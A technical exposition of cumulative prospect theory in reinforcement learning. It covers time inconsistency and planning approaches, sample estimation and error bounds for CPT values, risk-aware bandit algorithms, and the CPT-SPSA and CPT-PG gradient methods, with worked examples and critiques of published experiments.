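The proof requires probability weighting to be stronger than loss aversion. More exactly, there must be some probability p for which

w⁺(p) > λp / (1 − p + λp) and w⁻(1 − p) < (1 − p) / (1 − p + λp).

With the standard weighting function for gains and λ = 2.25, the probability p of winning the prize can be as high as 7.2%, so the prize need not be extremely rare. Ebert and Strack treat the usual power-shaped value function separately and get similar results. Their argument allows any reference point, including one that moves. By contrast, a risk-averse person who maximises expected utility stops at once in any fair or unfavourable game.

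The result also applies to investment. An unaware CPT investor with an option to buy an asset would never use it, even for an immediate profit, because the investor always prefers to wait for a larger one. The investor therefore ends up with nothing. An automated trader that repeatedly optimised the same criterion could make the same mistake.

Whether unaware gamblers ever stop depends on which gambles are available. In Barberis's casino, the last bet is an even chance of winning or losing $1, which cannot produce a rare large prize, so some gamblers do stop. Ebert and Strack replaced that last bet with a roulette bet on a single number, which wins once in 37 spins, and found that a gambler with Tversky and Kahneman's parameters never stops, with or without a deadline. *Randomized strategies and prospect theory in a dynamic context* (Henderson, Hobson and Tse, 2017) showed that gamblers in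 Ebert and Strack's setting may stop voluntarily if they can make random decisions. This weakens the claim that unaware gamblers never stop, but it does not remove the time inconsistency behind it.

### Committing, anticipating or replanning

Economists distinguish three ways of dealing with time inconsistency. A committed planner chooses the best plan at the start and keeps to it. A sophisticated planner cannot commit, so it plans around what it predicts its later selves will choose. A naive planner finds the best plan anew at every step, each time wrongly assuming that it will follow that plan.

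The three approaches can lead to different outcomes in the earlier example. Suppose the system can accept a sure $800 instead of the 25% chance of reaching the choice. The $800 has a value of 359, between the values of the two plans.

| Approach | Sure $800 | If it reaches the choice | CPT value at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed | Refuses it | Gambles on $4,000 | 386 |
| Sophisticated | Accepts it | Does not arise | 359 |
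| Naive | Refuses it | Takes the sure $3,000 | 334 |

The naive planner refuses $800 because it expects to gamble, and then does not gamble. The sophisticated planner avoids this mistake by accepting the $800. Commitment has the highest value at the start because a planner that can commit can choose any plan, including those the other two end up following.

Planning for later selves can also lead to excessive caution. *Never, Ever Getting Started* studies a CPT decision-maker who is aware of the inconsistency but cannot commit. For the parameters that experiments support, such a person never gambles or invests in the stock market, however high the expected gain. A designer who chose this approach to avoid endless gambling could therefore end up with a system that never takes a worthwhile risk. (Sophisticated planning works backwards from the end, as nested CPT does, but each self still evaluates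 the distribution of the final return.)

Ordinary training with a fixed policy amounts to commitment. The optimiser scores complete runs from their starting point and adjusts the policy to raise that score. In use, the system follows the policy without recalculating. If it reaches the choice between $3,000 and the gamble, it gambles, even though the sure sum has the higher CPT value at that moment. A user who is watching may then want to intervene, and would be right to do so by their own CPT value at that moment.

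A designer can also lose the commitment by accident. A system that searches for a new best plan during the run is a naive planner, even if each search is perfect. Starting training runs in the middle of a task, which engineers sometimes do to give the system more practice at difficult situations, can also remove the commitment. The optimiser learns to take the sure $3,000 if every run starts at the choice, but learns to gamble if every run starts one stage earlier. The starting point is therefore part of the objective, and the designer has to set it as deliberately as the reference point.

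## Estimating the CPT value from samples

To compare policies, a designer needs the CPT value of each one. Computing it exactly requires the whole distribution of returns, which is usually unknown, but the designer can sample returns by running the policy many times in a simulator. The returns from n runs form an empirical distribution, in which each return has probability 1/n. The standard estimate is the CPT value of that distribution.

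### A calculation with five returns

The estimate takes four steps:

1. Run the policy n times and sort the returns from lowest to highest. Statisticians call the sorted sample the order statistics.
2. Subtract the reference point from each return and apply the value function for gains or losses.
3. Multiply each result by its decision weight. For the return in position i, the weight is w⁺((n − i + 1)/n) − w⁺((n − i)/n) if it is a gain and w⁻(i/n) − w⁻((i − 1)/n) if it is a loss.
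4. Add up the gains and subtract the losses.

Suppose the delivery van takes a new route five times and earns $131, $21, $181, $96 and $61. The calculation below uses a reference point of $81 and the standard parameters.

| Return | Gain or loss | Decision weight | Felt size | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | −60 | w⁻(0.2) = 0.257 | 82.60 | −21.23 |
| 61 | −20 | w⁻(0.4) − w⁻(0.2) = 0.135 | 31.41 | −4.23 |
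| 96 | +15 | w⁺(0.6) − w⁺(0.4) = 0.104 | 10.84 | +1.13 |
| 131 | +50 | w⁺(0.4) − w⁺(0.2) = 0.109 | 31.27 | +3.42 |
| 181 | +100 | w⁺(0.2) = 0.261 | 57.54 | +15.01 |

The estimate is about −5.9, although the five returns average $17 more than the reference point.

*Weighted bandits* (Gopalan, Prashanth and colleagues, 2016) uses these weights for its main algorithm. The earlier preprint by Prashanth and colleagues prints a slightly different sum for gains, which gives each gain the weight of the next higher return and leaves out the highest return. In the example, the $131 would get the weight 0.261, the $181 would not count, and the estimate would be −16.1. With thousands of runs, neighbouring returns are usually so close that the shift hardly matters. A programmer can check for the error by running the code on a single gain, for which the printed sum has no terms and gives zero.

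### The weight of the extremes

If all the returns are gains, the decision weights add up to 1, but the highest and lowest returns get far more than an equal share. These are the weights with γ = 0.61:

| Runs | Equal share | Weight of the best return | Weight of the worst return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 5.5% | 8.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.36% | 0.59% |

Because the weighting function is steep near 0 and 1, the best of 1,000 returns counts for about 14 times as much as it would in an ordinary average, and the best of 10,000 for about 36 times as much. More runs reduce the influence of any one return, but only slowly.

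A sample may also miss a rare outcome entirely. With 1,000 runs, an outcome with a probability of one in 10,000 has a 90% chance of never appearing. If a designer repeats the estimate several times, most of the results will then agree with each other and share the same error. The omission often matters little for an average, but CPT would have given the missing outcome a weight 36 times its probability.

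### Why the estimate is biased

Suppose a gamble pays $100 with a probability of 1% and otherwise nothing. If felt value equals money, its CPT value is $5.53. A sample of 100 runs has a 37% chance of containing no wins, which makes the estimate zero. One win gives an estimate of $5.53, but two wins give only $8.11, because the weighting function flattens as the probability rises. Averaged over all possible samples, the estimate is $4.38, which is 21% too low. The ordinary average is unbiased, since a second win raises it by as much as the first.

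Similarly, if the gamble instead has a 1% chance of losing $100, the estimated loss is on average 17% too small. With few runs, the estimate therefore tends to understate both the appeal of long shots and the severity of rare disasters under the chosen objective.

Averaging many small estimates does not help. Ten estimates from 100 runs each still average $4.38. Pooling the 1,000 runs and sorting them once reduces the shortfall to about 1.4%. Prashanth and colleagues proved that the estimate converges to the true value as the number of runs grows, under conditions that include a finite CPT value. (When they use it inside an optimiser, they increase the number of runs as training proceeds, so that the bias disappears.)

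### How many runs are enough?

For simplicity, suppose all returns are gains and the felt gain never exceeds M. Let S(z) be the true probability that the felt gain exceeds z, and let Ŝ(z) be the fraction of the n runs in which it does. The derivation of the error bound has three parts:

1. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, the largest gap between S and Ŝ at any z exceeds g with a probability of at most 2 exp(−2ng²). This holds for every distribution.
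2. Suppose the weighting function has Hölder exponent h and constant L, meaning that a change of g in the probability changes the weight by at most Lg^h. If h = 1, the function is called Lipschitz, and L is a limit on its slope.
3. The CPT value is the area under the curve w⁺(S(z)) from 0 to M. If the curve is nowhere wrong by more than Lg^h, the area is wrong by at most LMg^h.

Setting LMg^h equal to the tolerated error ε and solving for g gives the bound that Gopalan and colleagues state:

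P(error > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2n(ε/LM)^(2/h)).

The number of runs needed to guarantee an error of at most ε therefore grows like 1/ε² for a Lipschitz weighting function and like 1/ε^(2/h) in general. If there are both gains and losses, the designer can allow half the error for each. Prashanth and colleagues found the same rates earlier, but their printed sample size contains (LM)² where it should have (LM)^(2/h). When h is below 1, the printed formula would give a different number of runs for returns measured in cents than for the same returns measured in dollars.

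Near zero, Tversky and Kahneman's weighting function for gains behaves like p^0.61, so h = 0.61 and 2/h is about 3.3. Under the bound, halving the error takes about 10 times as many runs, compared with four times as many for the plain average. For an error of at most 5% of M with 95% confidence, the bound requires about 740 runs for the plain average and 172,000 for the CPT value.

This is only an upper limit on the runs needed, and it is a loose one for the standard parameters. The largest gap between S and Ŝ usually occurs near the middle of the distribution, but the derivation assumes that it occurs where the weighting function is steepest. At the ends, where the function really is steep, the observed fractions are more accurate. For a small probability p, the typical error in the observed fraction is √(p/n), and the slope of the weighting function is roughly γp^(γ − 1). The typical error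 in the weight is the product of the two,

γp^(γ − 1/2) / √n.

If γ is above 1/2, the error in the estimated probability weight does not grow as p gets smaller. A similar calculation works near p = 1. Therefore, with the standard parameters and bounded returns, the average error in the CPT value shrinks like 1/√n, and four times as many runs are enough to halve it. If γ were below 1/2, outcomes with a probability near 1/n would cause the largest errors, which would shrink only like n^(−γ).

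If the return can take only a few values, the slope matters only near the cumulative probabilities that occur. Prashanth and colleagues derive a separate bound of order 1/ε² for this case. The van's third route, which returned $31, $131 or $181, depends on w⁺ at 0.8 and 0.3 and on w⁻ at 0.2. The slopes there are 0.84, 0.54 and 0.76, so the weights are no more sensitive to sampling error than the probabilities are. The route's CPT value is 9.28, and the standard error of the estimate is about 3.5 with 100 runs and 1.7 with 400. So 100 runs are usually enough to distinguish this route from the ring road, whose value is zero.

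### Unbounded returns

The derivation above fails if felt gains have no upper limit, because M is then infinite. *A Wasserstein distance approach for concentration of empirical risk estimates* (Prashanth and Bhat, 2019) instead measures the error in the distribution by the Wasserstein distance, which is the area between the cumulative probability curves of two distributions. This distance can be finite even when returns are unbounded.

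For CVaR, this distance limits the error. If CVaR averages the worst tenth of outcomes, two distributions $1 apart have CVaRs that differ by at most $10. The CPT value has no such limit. A one-in-a-million chance of $1 million is also $1 away from getting nothing for certain, but if felt value equals money, its CPT value is $219. Rarer and larger prizes with the same average have even higher CPT values.

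Prashanth and Bhat therefore truncate the sample before estimating the CPT value. They replace every return beyond a cut-off with zero and raise the cut-off as the number of runs, n, grows. A lower cut-off limits the influence of a few extreme samples but ignores more of the true distribution. The cut-off grows like √(ln n) if the distribution's tails fall off at least as fast as those of a normal curve, and like ln n if they fall off exponentially.

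These guarantees are weaker than those for bounded returns. In the first case, the bound applies only to errors above a minimum that shrinks roughly like n^(−h(1 − h)). With h = 0.61, halving this minimum takes about 18 times as many runs. The guarantees do not cover the CPT value of returns with heavy tails, such as tails that fall off like a power of the return.

The proofs also require the slope of the value function to stay between two positive limits. The standard power function doesn't meet this requirement, because its slope is infinite at the reference point and approaches zero for very large gains. A designer could keep the slope for gains between about 0.17 and 1 by replacing the curve with straight lines below $1 and above $1 million. This is unnecessary in most reinforcement learning, because returns are bounded.

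### Using runs from another policy

Sometimes the designer has only records of an old policy and wants to estimate the value of a new one without trying it, which is called off-policy estimation. The usual approach gives each recorded run an importance weight, the probability of its actions under the new policy divided by their probability under the old one. Suppose the old policy took the tunnel half the time and the new one would take it 80% of the time. A recorded tunnel run then counts as 1.6 runs, and a ring-road run as 0.4.

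The designer can sort the returns as before, but has to replace the equal shares of 1/n with these importance weights, scaled to add up to 1. The weighting functions then apply to the cumulative totals. The weights can become very large because the ratios for successive decisions multiply. If the new policy is 10% more likely than the old one to take each of 100 recorded actions, the run's weight before scaling is almost 14,000. A single return can then make up most of the estimated distribution. If the old policy never took an action, its records contain no information about the returns that follow.

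### Smoothing the ends of the weighting function

Another way to limit the influence of rare outcomes is to change the weighting function itself. Lepel and Barakat give a formula that cuts off the two steep ends and stretches the rest to run from 0 to 1 again. If s is the width of each removed end, the new function is

w_s(p) = [w(s + (1 − 2s)p) − w(s)] / [w(1 − s) − w(s)].

They introduce it because their gradient method requires the slope of w to change at a limited rate, a condition that the usual weighting functions violate at 0 and 1. It also makes w Lipschitz, so the error bound of order 1/ε² applies. The table shows the effect on Tversky and Kahneman's function for gains. The last column gives the number of runs that guarantees an error of at most 1% of M with 95% confidence.

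| Width removed | Steepest slope | Weight of a 1% chance | Factor for a one-in-a-million chance | Runs by the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | infinite | 5.5% | 219 | 34 million |
| 0.001 | 14.4 | 4.6% | 8.9 | 3.8 million |
| 0.01 | 5.6 | 3.0% | 3.6 | 580,000 |

Cutting off 0.01 at each end reduces the required number of runs by a factor of almost 60, but it also removes nearly half the weight of a 1% chance. With the standard value function, the system would no longer prefer a long shot to its average payoff when the chance of winning is below about one in 40,000.

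Smoothing changes the objective for ordinary probabilities too. With a width of 0.01 for both gains and losses, the CPT value of the van's third route rises from 9.3 to 10.9. More runs will not remove this difference, because the estimate now converges to the value under the smoothed weighting function. Anyone who smooths the weighting function to make training easier should therefore also score the final policy with the original function.

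### Learning while choosing

So far, the designer could run each policy as often as necessary before choosing one. In a bandit problem, a system has to learn from its choices while it is in use. It repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and observes a reward from the chosen arm's unknown distribution. Its regret is the total value it loses by not always choosing the best arm. A good algorithm tries each arm often enough to judge it but wastes few choices on bad ones.

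Ordinary bandit algorithms compare averages, so they can settle on the wrong arm when the objective distorts probabilities. In the earlier example, one delivery job has a 50% chance of paying $100, an average of $50, and the other has a 10% chance of paying $250, an average of $25. If felt value equals money, the distorted values are $42.1 and $46.6, so the second job is better. An algorithm that learns the averages will almost always choose the first job, and its regret will grow by about $4.50 each time it does.

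Gopalan and colleagues adapted a standard method called UCB (upper confidence bound) to this problem. Their algorithm, W-UCB, estimates each arm's distorted value from its sorted rewards and adds an allowance for uncertainty,

LM(3 ln m / 2l)^(h/2),

where m is the number of the current round and l is how often the system has tried that arm. It then picks the arm with the highest total. (They write the method for costs, so they subtract the allowance and pick the lowest.) An arm that the system has rarely tried has a large allowance and gets another chance.

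Let Δ be the difference in distorted value between the best arm and a worse one. Over n rounds, W-UCB tries the worse arm on average at most about

1.5 (2LM/Δ)^(2/h) ln n

times, and each try costs Δ. The regret from that arm is therefore of order ln n / Δ^(2/h − 1). When Δ is half as large, the bound on regret doubles if h = 1, but grows almost fivefold if h = 0.61. A second bound, which does not depend on Δ, grows like n^(1 − h/2) apart from logarithmic factors. That is √n for h = 1 and about n^0.7 for h = 0.61.

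These guarantees can be very weak in practice. For the two delivery jobs, the limit on wrong choices is higher than the total number of choices until the system has made almost 800 million choices. The actual number of wrong choices may be far smaller, because the limit comes from the same loose error bound.

Gopalan and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can achieve a better order of regret for all weighting functions with a given h. But their worst case is a function that is infinitely steep at a probability of 50%, where observed fractions are least accurate. Tversky and Kahneman's function is steep only near 0% and 100%, so a better algorithm for it may exist. Prashanth and Bhat state a regret bound of order ln n / Δ for CPT for every h, but their error bound implies it only when h = 1.

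*A Survey of Risk-Aware Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) singles out CPT as a risk measure that does not satisfy the survey's Lipschitz condition, so algorithms for CPT need separate error bounds.

### Many routes with a common structure

A road network can have too many routes to try each one separately. For this case, Gopalan and colleagues assume that the average delay on a route is the sum of the average delays on its road segments, and that the noise on each segment follows a normal distribution with a known spread. Their algorithm, WOFUL, learns the segment delays and uses them to calculate the distorted delay of every route. With d segments, its regret is of order d√n apart from logarithmic factors, the same as without distortion. The weighting function need not be Hölder continuous.

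This works because the system is given the shape of the noise, including its rare extremes, and has to learn only the averages. Adding an amount b to every possible delay changes the distorted delay by at most 2|b|, so a small error in the estimated average causes only a small error in the distorted delay. The result does not apply to roads where accidents occasionally cause delays of unknown size. If the noise is the same on every route, the distortion does not change the routes' ranking, and the method reduces to the ordinary one.

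### Competing for the same options

*Matching Markets meet Cumulative Prospect Theory* (Kunisetty and Ghosh, 2026) extends the bandit problem to several players who compete for the same arms, as when businesses compete to hire the same freelancers. Each arm has a known ranking of the players and accepts the highest-ranked one that applies, but the players have to learn their own preferences. The algorithm looks for the stable matching that is best for the players. A matching is stable if no player and arm would both prefer each other to their current partners.

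In their basic algorithm, the players take turns trying all the arms until each player knows its top choices, then use the Gale–Shapley procedure, a standard method for finding stable matchings. With K arms, T rounds and a smallest relevant difference Δ, each player's regret is at most of order K ln T / Δ^(2/h). They prove a lower bound in which the exponent of Δ is smaller by one. An improved algorithm stops trying arms that are clearly worse, and reaches this lower bound when there are many more arms than players.

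The analysis also covers an adversary who tampers with the observed rewards. Players who know that the total change is at most C can allow for it by widening their margins of uncertainty. This adds a term of order K(C/Δ)^(1/h) to the regret bound. Doubling C doubles this term if h = 1 and roughly triples it if h = 0.61.

In a simulated market with two players and four arms, the ordinary algorithm settled on the wrong matching and its regret kept growing, while the regret of the CPT version levelled off. Kunisetty and Ghosh had chosen the arms so that the average and the distorted value would lead to different matchings. They also used a smooth weighting function,

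w(p) = p + 1.5p(1 − p)(1 − 2p),

which has a slope of at most 2.5. The experiments therefore do not test the steep functions for which h is below 1.

Their model also omits the value function, which undermines their opening example. A health official can save 200 lives for certain or take a 35% chance of saving 600. They write that most people choose the certain option because of probability weighting. But with weighting alone, the gamble is worth 207 lives under Tversky and Kahneman's weighting function and 271 under the one used in the experiments, so their algorithm would learn to take the gamble. In CPT, the preference for saving 200 comes from the curvature of the value function.

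## Improving a policy by gradient methods

Once designers can estimate a policy's CPT value, they can change the policy to raise it. Most policies depend on adjustable numbers called parameters, such as the weights of a neural network. A small change in the parameters slightly changes the probability of each action, and with it the CPT value. The gradient lists the slope of the CPT value with respect to each parameter. Gradient ascent estimates these slopes, moves each parameter a small distance in proportion to its slope, and repeats.

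The two main algorithms for optimizing the CPT value of the whole return estimate the gradient differently. CPT-SPSA, which Prashanth and colleagues introduced, compares the CPT values of two slightly different policies. Lepel and Barakat's method needs runs of only one policy because it also uses the probabilities with which that policy chose its actions.

### Moving every parameter at once

SPSA stands for simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation, a standard method for tuning simulations. The CPT version repeats five steps:

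1. Toss a fair coin for each parameter to get a random sign sᵢ, either +1 or −1.
2. Move every parameter by a distance c in the direction of its sign, run the resulting policy m times and estimate its CPT value, C₊.
3. Move every parameter from its original value by the same distance in the opposite direction, run that policy m times and estimate its CPT value, C₋.
4. Estimate the slope for parameter i as (C₊ − C₋) / (2c sᵢ).
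5. Add a small multiple of the estimated slope to each parameter. If a parameter leaves its permitted range, put it back at the nearest permitted value.

Suppose there are two parameters with true slopes of 3 and 1. If both are changed in the same direction, their effects add and both slopes are estimated as 4. If they are changed in opposite directions, the effects partly cancel and the estimates are 2 and −2. Each case is equally likely, so the estimates average 3 and 1, the true slopes.

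SPSA needs only two batches of runs for each update, however many parameters the policy has. Moving one parameter at a time would take 2,000 batches for a policy with 1,000 parameters. However, SPSA's estimates are noisy because each estimated slope also includes the slopes of all the other parameters, with random signs. If d parameters have equal slopes, the typical error in each estimate is √(d − 1) times the slope itself, even when the two CPT values are exact. For 324 parameters, the error is about 18 times the slope.

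### Why the batch has to grow

With a large c, the algorithm measures the average slope over a wide range instead of the slope at the current parameters, so c has to shrink as training proceeds. But the estimated CPT values contain errors, and dividing by 2c magnifies them when c is small. If the two estimates are each wrong by 0.5, in opposite directions, the estimated slope is wrong by 0.5 when c is 1 and by 50 when c is 0.01.

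Random errors largely cancel over many updates if the step size shrinks fast enough. Bias does not cancel, and the sample estimate of the CPT value is biased. The number of runs therefore has to grow fast enough for the error to shrink faster than c. Prashanth and colleagues bound the error by a multiple of m^(−h/2), where h is the Hölder exponent of the weighting function, so they require

1 / (m^(h/2) c) → 0.

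Suppose that at update k the distance c is proportional to k^(−b) and the number of runs m is proportional to k^q. The expression is then proportional to k^(b − qh/2), which goes to zero only if b < qh/2. The preprint gives the opposite inequality, b > qh/2, as an example of a choice that meets the condition. Following that example could make the error grow. With h = 0.61, b = 0.101 and q = 0.2, the printed inequality holds, but the error bound grows like k^0.04. For this b, m has to grow faster than k^0.33 for the bound to go to zero.

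Prashanth and colleagues prove that the parameters converge to the set of stationary points if the correct condition holds and the CPT value changes smoothly with the parameters. This set includes points on the edge of the permitted range where the gradient points outwards.

### The traffic lights in detail

In the traffic-light experiment, the policy's inputs were the queue in each lane, the time since each light had turned red and the drivers' delays. Its actions were the combinations of lights that can safely be green together. For each path through the road network, the algorithm estimated a CPT value from a sample of individual drivers' delays. It then averaged these values, weighting each path by its share of the traffic. The probability distribution therefore describes how delays differ between drivers on the same path.

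Prashanth and colleagues used SPSA to train three policies, which optimized the CPT value, the value function alone and the average delay, respectively. They trained each policy for 200 iterations, with two 500-step simulations per iteration, and then tested it in 100 simulations of 1,000 steps. The policy trained on the CPT value achieved the highest CPT value of the three, and the fixed lights had a CPT value of −46.14.

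The fixed lights' negative score probably comes from loss aversion. Although the fixed lights also supplied the reference point, their delays vary around it, and the losses count more than equal gains. The published histograms show only CPT values, so they do not show how much, if at all, the winning policy's higher score came at the expense of average delay.

The experiment also did not follow the convergence conditions closely. The training simulations had a fixed length, so the sample did not grow systematically. The distance c shrank only from 1.9 to 1.1 over the 200 iterations, which is large given that every parameter started at 1. The algorithm therefore compared quite different policies, which can work well but is far from measuring a local slope.

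A deep neural network has too many parameters for SPSA to be practical. *Deep CPT-RL* (Markowitz, Chau and Wang, 2021) therefore trained a network conventionally first, then used SPSA to retrain only its top layers on the CPT value. The simulated robot had to cross a crowd of people who could not see it, and a collision ended the run. According to the abstract, retraining with proper settings made bad outcomes less frequent than training on expected reward did, and made the best outcomes only slightly worse. On average the retrained robot moved more deliberately and made more progress before a collision.

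### Replacing the return with a multiplier

Unlike SPSA, which ignores how the return came about, ordinary policy gradient methods use the known probabilities of the actions in each run. The simplest such method, REINFORCE (1992), adds up the gradients of the logarithms of these probabilities for each run. Moving the parameters in the direction of this sum, the run's log-gradient, makes the run more probable. REINFORCE multiplies each run's log-gradient by its return and averages the products over all runs, so that runs with high returns become more probable.

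Lepel and Barakat prove that the same procedure works for the CPT value if a multiplier φ replaces the return R:

gradient of the CPT value = average of φ(R) × log-gradient of the run,

φ(R) = ∫₀^{u⁺(R)} w⁺′(P(u⁺ > z)) dz − ∫₀^{u⁻(R)} w⁻′(P(u⁻ > z)) dz.

Here w⁺′ and w⁻′ are the slopes of the weighting functions, and P(u⁺ > z) is the chance that a new run of the same policy has a felt gain above z. The derivation for gains has four steps:

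1. With finitely many states, actions and time steps, there are finitely many possible felt gains, y₁ < … < y_K. Set y₀ = 0 and let P_k be the chance of a felt gain of at least y_k. The gain part of the CPT value is the sum of (y_k − y_{k−1}) w⁺(P_k).
2. The parameters affect only the chances P_k. By the chain rule, the gradient is the sum of (y_k − y_{k−1}) w⁺′(P_k) times the gradient of P_k.
3. P_k is the total probability of all runs that reach y_k. The gradient of a run's probability is that probability times the gradient of its logarithm. The logarithm is a sum of terms for the policy's actions and terms for the environment's responses, and the parameters affect only the former. The gradient of P_k is therefore the average log-gradient, with runs that fall short of y_k counting as zero.
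4. Now collect the terms for a single run. Its log-gradient appears once for each level y_k that it reaches, multiplied by (y_k − y_{k−1}) w⁺′(P_k). These factors add up to the first integral in φ.

The same argument gives the integral for losses, with a minus sign. If the weighting functions leave probabilities unchanged, their slopes are 1 and φ(R) is the felt value of the return. If felt value also equals the amount gained or lost and the reference point is zero, then φ(R) = R and the method is REINFORCE.

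For example, suppose a policy's return is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 5. Let felt value equal the return, and let w(p) = 2p − p². This function has slope 2 − 2p and gives extra weight to good outcomes.

| Return | Increase over the return below | Chance of reaching it | Slope of w | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 + 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 + 1 × 1 = 1.5 |
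| 5 | 3 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 1.5 + 3 × 1.5 = 6 |

Moving a little probability from one return to another changes the CPT value by roughly the amount moved times the difference between the two returns' multipliers. For returns of 0 and 5 that difference is 6, so moving one percentage point from 0 to 5 should raise the CPT value by about 0.01 × 6 = 0.06. A direct calculation gives an increase from 3 to 3.0595.

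The delivery van's third route returns $31, $131 or $181, which is a loss of $50 or a gain of $50 or $100 relative to a reference point of $81. With the standard parameters, the multipliers for these outcomes are −53.6, 26.4 and 40.5. A run that loses $50 therefore moves the policy's parameters about twice as far as one that gains $50. Gaining $100 instead of $50 raises the multiplier by only 14.1, because the value function is concave for gains and the weighting function is flatter at a probability of 0.3 than at 0.8.

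The theorem also explains how training can arrive at a random policy. In the earlier example, option A gives a return of 1, and option B gives 1.5 or 0 with equal probability. When the policy chooses B less than 20% of the time, the multiplier is 0.56 for a return of 1 and 3.06 for a return of 1.5. B's average multiplier is 1.53, which is higher than A's, so training makes B more likely. Above 20%, the multiplier for 1.5 falls to 0.83 and B's average to 0.42, which is lower than A's, so training makes B less likely. The policy therefore settles at the best mixture, which chooses B 20% of the time.

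### Estimating the multipliers

The multipliers depend on probabilities that the designer does not know. Lepel and Barakat's algorithm, CPT-PG, estimates them afresh at every update:

1. Run the current policy m times and record the returns and log-gradients.
2. Run it another n times and sort the felt gains and the felt losses of these runs.
3. For each of the m runs, go up the sorted felt gains from zero to the run's own felt gain. Multiply the length of each interval by the slope of w⁺ at the fraction of the n runs that lie above it, and add up the products. Do the same for losses and subtract the result.
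4. Multiply each run's log-gradient by its estimated multiplier, average over the m runs, and move the parameters in that direction.

The sorting adds little computation. Lepel and Barakat's code uses one batch of runs for both purposes, which saves simulations, but their proofs do not cover this procedure.

The estimate is biased because a weighting function's slope usually does not change in proportion to the probability. Lepel and Barakat measured the effect in a test of random policies like the coin-toss example, with 100 training runs of 1,000 updates for each batch size. The best policy chose the safe option 80% of the time. The trained policies approached this mixture as the batch size grew, with an error roughly proportional to one over the square root of the batch size. Policies trained with small batches gambled too often. A designer who needs a particular mixture should therefore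 check that it does not change with a larger batch.

### Assumptions and guarantees

The theorem requires a finite number of steps, continuous value functions, differentiable weighting functions and a policy that gives every action a nonzero probability. The algorithm's guarantees also require limits on felt value, on the log-gradients and on how fast the slopes of the weighting functions change. The usual weighting functions meet the last condition only if their ends are smoothed. Many of Lepel and Barakat's tests use piecewise linear functions, whose slopes jump at the corners, so the guarantees do not apply to those tests.

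Under these conditions, the number of runs that is enough to guarantee an error of at most ε in the gradient is of order 1/ε², apart from logarithmic factors, and grows with the square of the number of steps in a run. It depends directly on the number of parameters only through a logarithm. At 95% confidence, going from a thousand parameters to a million raises the bound on m by about 60%.

To bring the size of the gradient below ε, the algorithm needs on the order of 1/ε² updates, each using on the order of 1/ε² runs. The total is of order 1/ε⁴, so halving ε takes about 16 times as many runs. If the batches stay the same size, the bias remains and the algorithm reaches only an approximate stationary point. For exact convergence, m and n must grow without limit and the step size must shrink. The batches can grow at any rate, unlike in SPSA, because the algorithm never divides the bias by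 a shrinking distance.

The guarantee covers only stationary points. It gives no limit on how far the final CPT value is below the best possible one.

### Choosing between a safe and a risky option

Lepel and Barakat first tested CPT-PG on two problems, each a choice between a safe option and a risky one. In the first, the safe option gives a reward of 2, and the risky one gives 5 or nothing with equal probability. In the second, the same amounts are losses. They compared CPT-PG, with a = 0.6 and λ = 2.5, against ordinary REINFORCE and a policy gradient for the exponential utility function 2(1 − exp(−x/2)).

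The main text describes a weighting function that underweights a probability of one half, but the coefficients in the appendix, if read in pairs, give w(p) = p, which doesn't distort probabilities. The values below use undistorted probabilities.

| Criterion | Sure gain of 2 | Risky gain | Sure loss of 2 | Risky loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 2 | 2.5 | −2 | −2.5 |
| Exponential utility | 1.26 | 0.92 | −3.44 | −11.18 |
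| CPT value functions | 1.52 | 1.31 | −3.79 | −3.28 |

The trained policies followed these values. REINFORCE took the risky gain and the sure loss, and exponential utility took the safe option both times. Only CPT-PG matched the usual human pattern of taking the sure gain and the risky loss.

The last row of the table uses the value functions alone and still reproduces both choices. Expected utility with an S-shaped utility function can therefore account for them, contrary to Lepel and Barakat's conclusion. Underweighting a probability of one half would strengthen both preferences, but neither depends on it. The test confirms that the algorithm finds the better option under its objective and demonstrates the effect of the reference point, but it provides no evidence about probability weighting.

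### The risky gridworld

A second test was meant to show the effect of overweighting rare events. The system crosses a five-by-five grid from one corner to the opposite one. An ordinary step carries a penalty of 10, and reaching the goal gives a reward of 50,000. Two cells carry a penalty of 1,000. A third gives a reward of one million with a probability of 1% and otherwise a penalty of 1,000. The policy from CPT-PG was more likely to enter this third cell than a policy trained on exponential utility, and Lepel and Barakat attribute this partly to probability weighting.

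The comparison does not isolate that cause. Entering the cell gains 10,000 − 990 = 9,010 on average, and the cell lies on one of the shortest paths to the goal, so a system that maximised average reward would enter it too. A system that used the paper's value function, with a = 0.6, but no probability weighting would also enter it, because the felt value of the run would average about 686 with one visit to the cell and 659 without.

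The baseline is also poor. As printed, its utility function, exp(−0.1x)/0.1, falls as the return rises, so a minus sign is probably missing. Even with the minus sign, the function is practically flat for returns above 100, so a run that earns 49,000 gets almost the same utility as one that earns a million. If its coefficients are read in pairs, the printed weighting function drops from 0.40 to 0.28 at a probability of 0.1 and from 0.92 to 0.73 at 0.9, so raising the probability of a prize can lower the prize's weight. A clearer test would use a cell with a negative average gain and compare CPT-PG with and without probability weighting.

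### CPT-PG against CPT-SPSA

Lepel and Barakat compared the two main algorithms on n × n grids, with n equal to 3, 5 and 9. The system starts in a corner, and the run ends when it reaches the opposite diagonal. All the cells on that diagonal give the same average reward but differ in risk, and the middle one gives a fixed reward. Each step carries a penalty of 1/n, and an attempt to leave the grid carries a penalty of 2/n.

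The policy was a table with an entry for each action in each cell, giving 36, 100 and 324 parameters for the three grid sizes. Lepel and Barakat tuned the step sizes of both algorithms and trained each one ten times. CPT-SPSA did worse as the grid grew, while CPT-PG was hardly affected. They ask readers to focus on this trend rather than the absolute scores.

The theory predicts this trend, because the noise in an SPSA estimate grows with the number of parameters. The trend also favours CPT-PG for neural networks, which have far more than 324 parameters. CPT-SPSA still has the advantage that it can tune any system that produces outcomes, even if its action probabilities are unknown. CPT-PG needs those probabilities to compute the log-gradients.

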